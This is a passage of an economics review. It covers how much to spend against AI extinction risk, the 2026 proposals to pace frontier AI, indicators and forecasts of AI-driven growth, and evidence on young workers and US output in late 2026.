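With the main values, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. This falls to 7.2 percent if spending a year's GDP would remove only 20 percent of the avoidable risk instead of 50, and to zero if it would remove only 10 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP was best in 65 percent of them, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent.

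The draft appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The draft values a remaining life at roughly 120 years of consumption, after adjusting for age and discounting, so this reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of income. The next table shows the results with every year's cost included.

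| Case | Best yearly spending by the draft's equations | With every year's cost included |
|---|---|---|
| Main values | 15.8% | 0% |
| Spending is less effective (ξ = 20%) | 7.2% | 0% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 2.7% |
| The risk is 5% instead of 1% | 33% | 8.3% |

With the main values, a dollar of spending then buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The abstract of the published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP can be justified in most cases, but the draft's equations support this for a 5 percent risk, the lower of the two medians in the survey, and not for a 1 percent risk.

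The case for spending also depends heavily on how much the first dollars reduce risk. One percent of US GDP is almost $300 billion, and the main values imply that spending this much once would lower the risk of extinction by only 0.0035 percentage points. A few billion dollars for the most promising safety research might lower it by more. Spending far below 1 percent of GDP could therefore be well worth it even if spending 16 percent would not be.

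### Objections to the calculation

Nobody has data on how often advanced AI kills everyone, so the risk estimates are opinions. AI researchers know the technology, but that doesn't make them good at forecasting events without precedent. The usual reply is that a government that ignores the risk is also estimating it, at zero. This is a good reason to include the risk but not to trust any particular result, since the result in the last table rises from nothing to 8 percent of GDP when the risk rises from 1 to 5 percent. The equations are more useful for working out how large the risk would have to be to justify a given policy.

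In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", because the danger depends on how carefully companies build it. This is a fair criticism of a model that treats the risk as fixed and offers only a choice between AI and no AI, but the spending model already lets people lower the risk.

The value of a statistical life may also be the wrong tool for valuing extinction risk. Drivers who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would not necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk, and many could not. Jones partly allows for this, because in his model giving up consumption hurts more when people have less left. He also tries a value of $5 million per life, which lowers his main result to 8.3 percent.

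But the method treats a 1 percent chance that all 340 million Americans die as equal to the certain death of 3.4 million. Many people would consider extinction worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild or continue what the dead had cared about. If they are right, the standard value is too low for weighing extinction risk.

Concern for future people supports the same conclusion. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, point out that extinction would prevent trillions of people from living. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not demand. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

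Jones also leaves future people out of his main results. When he includes one future generation as large as today's population, the value at stake triples, partly because newborns have more years ahead of them. At a 1 percent risk, with every year's cost included, this raises optimal spending from nothing to 2.7 percent of GDP. The case for spending at that risk may therefore depend on counting future people, while at a 5 percent risk the interests of people alive today are enough to justify it.

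### Why companies race

Even if everyone agreed on the right amount of caution, AI companies would probably choose less. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model six months early, and this would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone. If each life is valued at $10 million, the added risk costs Americans $3.4 trillion. If the company has 100,000 owners and employees, they bear only $1 billion of that cost, so they gain from the early release while everyone else loses far more.

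Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Competition makes this one worse, because if the company waits and a rival does not, the rival gets the $50 billion and the world faces nearly the same risk. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

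The textbook remedy is to charge the company for the harm. Jones asks whether governments should tax advanced chips and use the money for safety research. Such a tax would be easier to collect than a tax on risk, but it would fall on a hospital that uses AI to read scans as well as on a company training a dangerous model.

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in such practices. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Reputation can reward inexpensive practices that recruits and customers can see, but it is less likely to outweigh a $50 billion incentive to hurry.

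### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, partly because commercial incentives were making the risks worse (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). His November essay outlines a law for the most advanced AI with five parts:

- risk assessments before companies train or use a new frontier model
- testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees
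- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors
- government power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities

The waiting period addresses the feedback loop in AI research that could make growth explosive. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure from investors and competitors.

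Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. The first two columns of results below come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which uses the same group's model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
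|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in the first two columns) | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The gains are small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay gains even less, postponing dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. All these estimates depend on one model of AI progress and have wide margins of error. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two, far more than the estimate for any of these measures.

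A delay can still be useful if a company uses the time well. Anthropic moved staff to security during the training delay and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Short delays also sacrifice little growth. In the earlier example with a 5 percent risk, giving up two months of faster growth would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.04 percentage points.

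Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he would pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The externality argument supports Lifland on the need for an agreement, since a country that slows down alone has the same problem as a company that does. But it doesn't show that China would agree or that anyone could check whether it complied.

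### Safety rule or protection for the leaders?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed cost of audits but the many businesses that make small, specialised models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). For example, a $50 million audit would equal 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but all the revenue of a company with $50 million in sales.

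This objection is strongest against rules that cover every model. Amodei's proposals apply to frontier models, which only a few rich companies can train, so most small businesses would be exempt. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. Extending the rules to those models would bring back the problem Sacks describes.

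Sacks would rely on market pressure and product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union will apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026. Liability could work well for a faulty medical program, but it only weakly deters companies from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Even after a smaller catastrophe, a company could lose no more than it owned.

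Suspicion of the companies' motives is still reasonable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and questions whether the industry should police itself. A shared slowdown could protect the leader's position. It could also keep AI expensive, which in Athey and Scott Morton's model hurts the workers AI displaces.

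In September, Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but not to ask for an exemption from competition law, which he said would let them form a cartel. An agreement to delay new models resembles a cartel, since both restrict supply. A government could reduce this danger by setting the waiting period itself and leaving the companies to compete on price. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws of this kind.

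## Measuring which path the economy is on

Governments need different taxes, benefits and safety rules for an economy that AI transforms than for one that it changes slowly. In late 2026 they cannot tell from the statistics which one they have. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects on jobs so far fit both their modest scenario and the very beginning of their extreme one, because almost all the difference between the two comes after 2027.

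How quickly the figures could settle the question depends on how large the change is and how much growth varies anyway. To be fairly sure that average growth has risen, you need roughly this many years of data:

years needed ≈ (2 × s ÷ rise in growth)²

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much growth typically varies from year to year. The table assumes s is 1.5 percentage points for TFP growth and uses the rises that Korinek and colleagues' scenarios reach in 2030.

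| Scenario | Rise in TFP growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.2 points | 225 |
| Substantial | 1.3 points | 5 |
| Extreme | 6.3 points | Less than 1 |

TFP figures therefore could not distinguish the modest scenario from no AI soon enough to be useful. The extreme scenario would be obvious within a year of reaching full speed, but by then it would be late to prepare. An earlier warning would have to come from figures that change before productivity does.

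### A dashboard of indicators

In the 2024 draft of their agenda, Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose seven groups of indicators. The table's last column gives an obvious weakness of each.

| Group | Examples | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power, AI staff, energy | Companies may invest too much |
| Technology | Abilities of AI and robots, ease of replacing workers | High test scores may not mean useful work |
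| Production | Productivity, output, wages, jobs | Effects come late and have other causes |
| Financial markets | Share prices, energy prices, interest rates | Investors can be wrong |
| Industries | New industries, bankruptcies, market concentration | Ordinary competition changes these too |
| Income distribution | Labour share, income inequality | Trade, taxes and housing also matter |
| International | Terms of trade, income gaps between countries | Wars and commodity prices also matter |

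Inputs should change first, and they already have. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz 2025), a study for the TAI volume, collects forecasts that electricity demand from US data centres will grow by 7 to 18 percent a year until 2030. Over five years, demand would rise by 40 to 130 percent. But spending on inputs shows only what companies expect from AI. The dashboard also has hardly any thresholds, so two people could look at the same numbers and disagree about whether a transformation had begun.

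### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus had already designed more specific tests. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017; final version 2021), he asks whether computing could make growth accelerate without limit.

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, which means computers and software. Information capital improves quickly, while labour grows slowly or not at all:

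growth of output = a × (h + s × Y ÷ K) + (1 − a) × n

Here a is capital's share of income, h is how fast information capital improves, s is the share of output that people save, Y ÷ K is output per unit of capital, and n is the growth rate of labour. If the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is below one, a falls towards zero as computing gets cheaper, and growth slows to n. If the elasticity is above one, a rises towards one. Better computers then also raise Y ÷ K, which funds more computers, so growth keeps accelerating.

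Capital's share of income determines how much fast progress in computing adds to growth in the whole economy. If information capital, adjusted for quality, grows by 20 percent a year, it adds 1 percentage point to growth when it earns 5 percent of income and 16 points when it earns 80 percent. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and computing that improves by 10 percent a year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages also grow faster and faster, even as the labour share approaches zero.

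The model implies six tests. Brynjolfsson's Digital Economy Lab at Stanford now runs a monthly tracker that keeps three of them.

| Sign of accelerating growth | Nordhaus's result | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above one | Ambiguous, close to one | Dropped, because it is hard to estimate regularly |
| Rising productivity growth | No | No break from recent levels |
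| Rising capital share | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | No | Dropped, because theory does not give a clear direction |
| Rising share of information capital | Yes, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Fast productivity growth that statistics miss | No | Dropped for now, for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus counted growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity, and in his simulation this happens when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. The share had been rising by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

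His data ended around 2015, before modern language models. The estimate of a century is weaker than the tests themselves because it extends a straight line, while the hypothesis is that the line will bend upwards. The tests showed that acceleration had not begun, but not how suddenly it might.

The tracker in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) uses twelve data series. Five measure the three signs taken from Nordhaus, and the other seven include interest rates and electricity generation. In July, two series gave strong evidence of transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

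Even the two strong signals are weaker evidence than their label suggests. For each indicator, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate the values it might have taken if it had stayed near its 2010 level. A value higher than 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one higher than 80 percent as mild. An indicator that was already rising in 2010 can therefore score highly just by continuing to rise. Both strong signals, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue trends that began long before generative AI.

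A more specific indicator is the share of spending on a product that goes to the owners of capital, counted across the product's whole supply chain. If this share were 100 percent for electronics, machines would be making machines without human labour, which is the route to explosive growth in several of the models described earlier. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly. This is better evidence against an early transformation than average GDP growth, because the share measures one of the mechanisms directly.

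### Interest rates as an early signal

Interest rates could rise before output does, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer more. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

r = ρ + θ × g

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and θ, as in the calculations about catastrophic risk, is how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to them as they consume more. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. More productive machines would also raise rates, because companies would compete to borrow money to buy them.

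The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds as an indicator. In July 2026 the yield was elevated but still within its historical range, so the lab rated it as mild evidence. A yield at that level shows that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, though they may see a small chance of it. If they saw a 10 percent chance of 10 percent growth and otherwise expected 2 percent, the formula would add only about 0.8 percentage points to the interest rate, and government borrowing could easily raise it by as much.

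Low rates wouldn't prove that investors expect little from AI either. The formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth, but workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI have good reason to save more, which pushes rates down.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so it misses much of the benefit of free services. Coyle and Poquiz note that in mid-2025 about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 400 million weekly users subscribed to its standard paid service. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it.

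That is a little over half a percent of GDP. Spread over the roughly three years since ChatGPT appeared, it would have added almost 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. An omission of this size is as large as the whole rise in TFP growth in the modest scenario, but too small to hide the rise in the extreme scenario.

Quality is harder to measure. If a clinic charges the same price for a more accurate diagnosis, statisticians should record a fall in the price of health care and a rise in its quantity. In practice they often measure health care by its cost or revenue, which misses the improvement. The problem is worse for many public services, because statisticians value them by what they cost to provide. A benefits office that uses AI to process the same claims for a fifth less money may appear to produce less.

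Measured output can even fall when people are better off. Suppose 100 patients each pay $100 to see a doctor about a minor complaint, and a free chatbot then gives 40 of them equally good advice. Recorded spending on doctors falls by $4,000, although every patient gets the same help and 40 of them keep their $100. GDP recovers only when those patients spend the money on something else and the doctors fill the time with other work. This matters most during a fast transition, when these adjustments lag.

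Free AI that businesses use is a smaller problem for measuring total GDP, because it should eventually appear as higher output or lower prices of what those businesses sell. Nordhaus used this reasoning to test whether statisticians were missing a boom. If they were, productivity should have grown unusually fast in industries outside information technology, but up to 2014 it did not.

Coyle and Poquiz are more worried that the usual statistics miss how production is changing. If tables of what industries buy from each other had existed during the Industrial Revolution, they would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the factory system. Measuring that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, a newspaper may now employ a few editors to check articles that AI drafts, but statisticians still classify them under the same occupation as the reporters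 they replaced. British surveys from 2023 and 2024 found that about a fifth of businesses were using or testing AI, but not how much they used it.

Coyle and Poquiz suggest asking workers which tasks they do and how long each takes, and collecting data on firms' internal processes. Time is a useful measure because it can be compared across paid work, housework and free services. But technology companies hold much of the relevant data and would have to agree to share it.

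### What five groups of forecasters expect

Expert forecasts are another way to judge which path is more likely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average.

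Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do, by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance programming | Half of one-day jobs | Almost all five-day jobs | Better than every freelancer |
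| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–2029 | 2.0% a year | 2.6% a year | 3.3% a year |

Every group's median forecast, with no scenario assumed, was growth of about 2.5 percent a year up to 2030. That is half a percentage point above typical official and private forecasts, but close to the recent average. The next table shows what economists expect with and without rapid progress. The growth figures are averages over the five years before each date.

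| Economists' median forecast | Recent figure | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

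Most of the fall in labour-force participation by 2050 would happen even with slow progress in AI, largely because the population is ageing. With rapid progress, participation would be 4.2 points lower than with slow progress, a difference of about 10 million people. In the rapid scenario, AI experts expected growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2050, which was faster than economists expected, and superforecasters expected 4 percent.

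Economists expect growth of only 3.3 percent in the rapid scenario, while growth reaches 15 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, even though the extreme scenario leaves out capable robots. Timing explains part of the gap. Karger and colleagues asked about average growth from 2025 to 2029, but the rapid scenario describes abilities that AI might not have until the end of 2030. Averaged over the same five years, growth in the extreme scenario would be at most about 8 percent.

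Timing cannot explain the forecast of 3.5 percent for the late 2040s. Economists justified it by citing shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, political unrest, and slow adoption like that of electricity and computers. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Only about 2.5 percent of the experts they invited are in the final sample, so the economists may not be typical of the profession.

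The medians also don't show how uncertain forecasters are. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges of forecasts and found about a one in seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45 percent by 2050 if AI progress was rapid. That would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers of "We Must Act Now", argued in 2025 that economists disagree about AI's future mainly because they expect different rates of technical progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the forecasts (how widely possible outcomes are spread) into four parts. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one.

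| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | Growth to 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

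Most of the variance is uncertainty that each economist admits to. Karger and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the disagreement between economists is about the effects of capable AI in a given scenario, and hardly any is about how quickly AI will progress.

A small example helps explain these numbers. Suppose Ann sees a 10 percent chance of rapid progress and Ben a 50 percent chance, but both expect it to raise growth by one point. Their growth forecasts then differ by only 0.4 points. If they agreed on the chances but Ann expected 2 percent growth in every scenario and Ben 3 percent, their forecasts would differ by one point. Disagreement about AI's progress can make growth forecasts differ widely only if forecasters expect progress to have large effects. If Ann and Ben both expected rapid progress to add 20 points to growth, their forecasts would differ by 8 points, and Cunningham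 would be right about them.

The conclusion is also slightly stronger than the method allows. In the example, Ann and Ben might disagree about immigration or trade wars rather than AI, and the calculation would still count this as disagreement within a scenario. Two people might also picture different AI abilities when they read the same description, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, better tests of what AI can do would not resolve most of the disagreement among these economists, though evidence on what happens in firms that use it might.

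Economists and the public disagree much more about policy than about the economy. More than 70 percent of each group support retraining for displaced workers. But 57 percent of the public and only 14 percent of economists support a guaranteed government job for any adult who wants one, and 48 percent of the public and 37 percent of economists support a basic income of $1,000 a month. Different forecasts cannot explain much of this disagreement, since the two groups expect similar growth and labor force participation. Economists predicted that the job guarantee would raise participation more than any other policy in the survey, so their objections must concern its cost or the value of the jobs.

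### Are young workers losing out?

The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs appears among workers at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large US payroll company, to compare workers of the same age in jobs more and less exposed to AI. After generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell 13 percent relative to those in less exposed jobs. There was little effect on older workers. The paper's August 2026 update reports a 19 percent gap for young workers but no widespread displacement.

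These two findings are compatible because the group is small. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the data in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). If a fifth of them worked in the most exposed jobs, a gap of 19 percent would equal about 0.3 percent of all employment. The gap is also relative, so growth in other jobs could widen it even if no exposed jobs disappeared.

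The payroll data don't establish why some workers lost ground. Comparing workers within the same firm rules out the possibility that firms with many exposed workers had a bad few years, but it doesn't rule out causes that affect particular occupations. For example, the pandemic boom in hiring programmers ended at about the same time as ChatGPT was released. Employment trends are related to how much people use AI to automate an occupation's tasks, but not to how much they use it to assist workers, which is some evidence that AI is a cause.

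Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) could test the cause more directly in Denmark because they surveyed workers about AI use and matched the answers to official employment records. According to Karger and colleagues, they found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted generative AI. If firms were replacing beginners with AI, those that adopted it should have shown a larger decline. This is the best evidence against AI as the main cause. However, a firm might stop hiring because it expects to use AI later, and the Danish data come mostly from the chatbot period, before agents could do long tasks alone.

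Two studies from late 2026 also had different results. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that the total number of workers had not discernibly fallen. Employers often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so early displacement would produce this pattern, but so would a general slowdown that hit office jobs hardest. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else explains at least part of the decline.

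AI has therefore probably reduced opportunities for some young office workers, but nobody has shown how much of the gap it explains. The pattern would fit the start of the substantial or extreme scenario, where cognitive workers lose out first, and equally well a modest path in which only beginners are harmed.

### The US economy in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November. That is well above the 2.5 percent forecasters expected and not far below the 5.4 percent the substantial scenario reaches in 2030. But the figure covers only three months, and some of the growth came from investment in AI itself. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody finds a profitable use for it.

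Productivity is more informative because it shows whether people are producing more per hour worked. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, but above the 1.5 percent average of the 2010s and almost exactly what economists in the Karger survey expected for the late 2020s.

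In February, Brynjolfsson had argued that a productivity revival had begun and that it showed the power of AI. According to Fortune (2026), he had found a small group of users whose AI agents completed whole projects in hours instead of weeks. Five months later, his lab's tracker showed no break in productivity growth, and the November figure doesn't show one either. He may still be right about those users, since a few very productive people would hardly affect a national average. Heavy investment in reorganisation could also be holding down measured productivity for now, as the J-curve predicts.

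The fall in labour's share of income looks more dramatic. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But this doesn't show that the economy has already moved most of the way from Korinek and colleagues' starting point of 60 percent to the 45 percent in their extreme scenario.

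The two figures measure different things. Suppose a country has an income of $100, of which employees get $50, the self-employed get $10, the government gets $7 in sales taxes and similar charges, and the owners of capital get $33. Employees' pay alone is 50 percent of total income. Counting $6 of the self-employed income as pay for work makes the labour share 56 percent, and also leaving the taxes out of total income raises it to 60 percent, although nobody's income has changed. The 55.5 percent in the Karger survey is a third measure.

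Therefore, only changes within one series can usefully be compared with the scenarios. Nordhaus estimates that labour's share was already falling by about half a percentage point a year between 2000 and 2015, so a continued slow decline would be weak evidence of an effect from AI. From late 2026 to the start of 2030, the share would have to fall by a little over 1 point a year to reach the substantial scenario and by more than 4 points a year to reach the extreme one.
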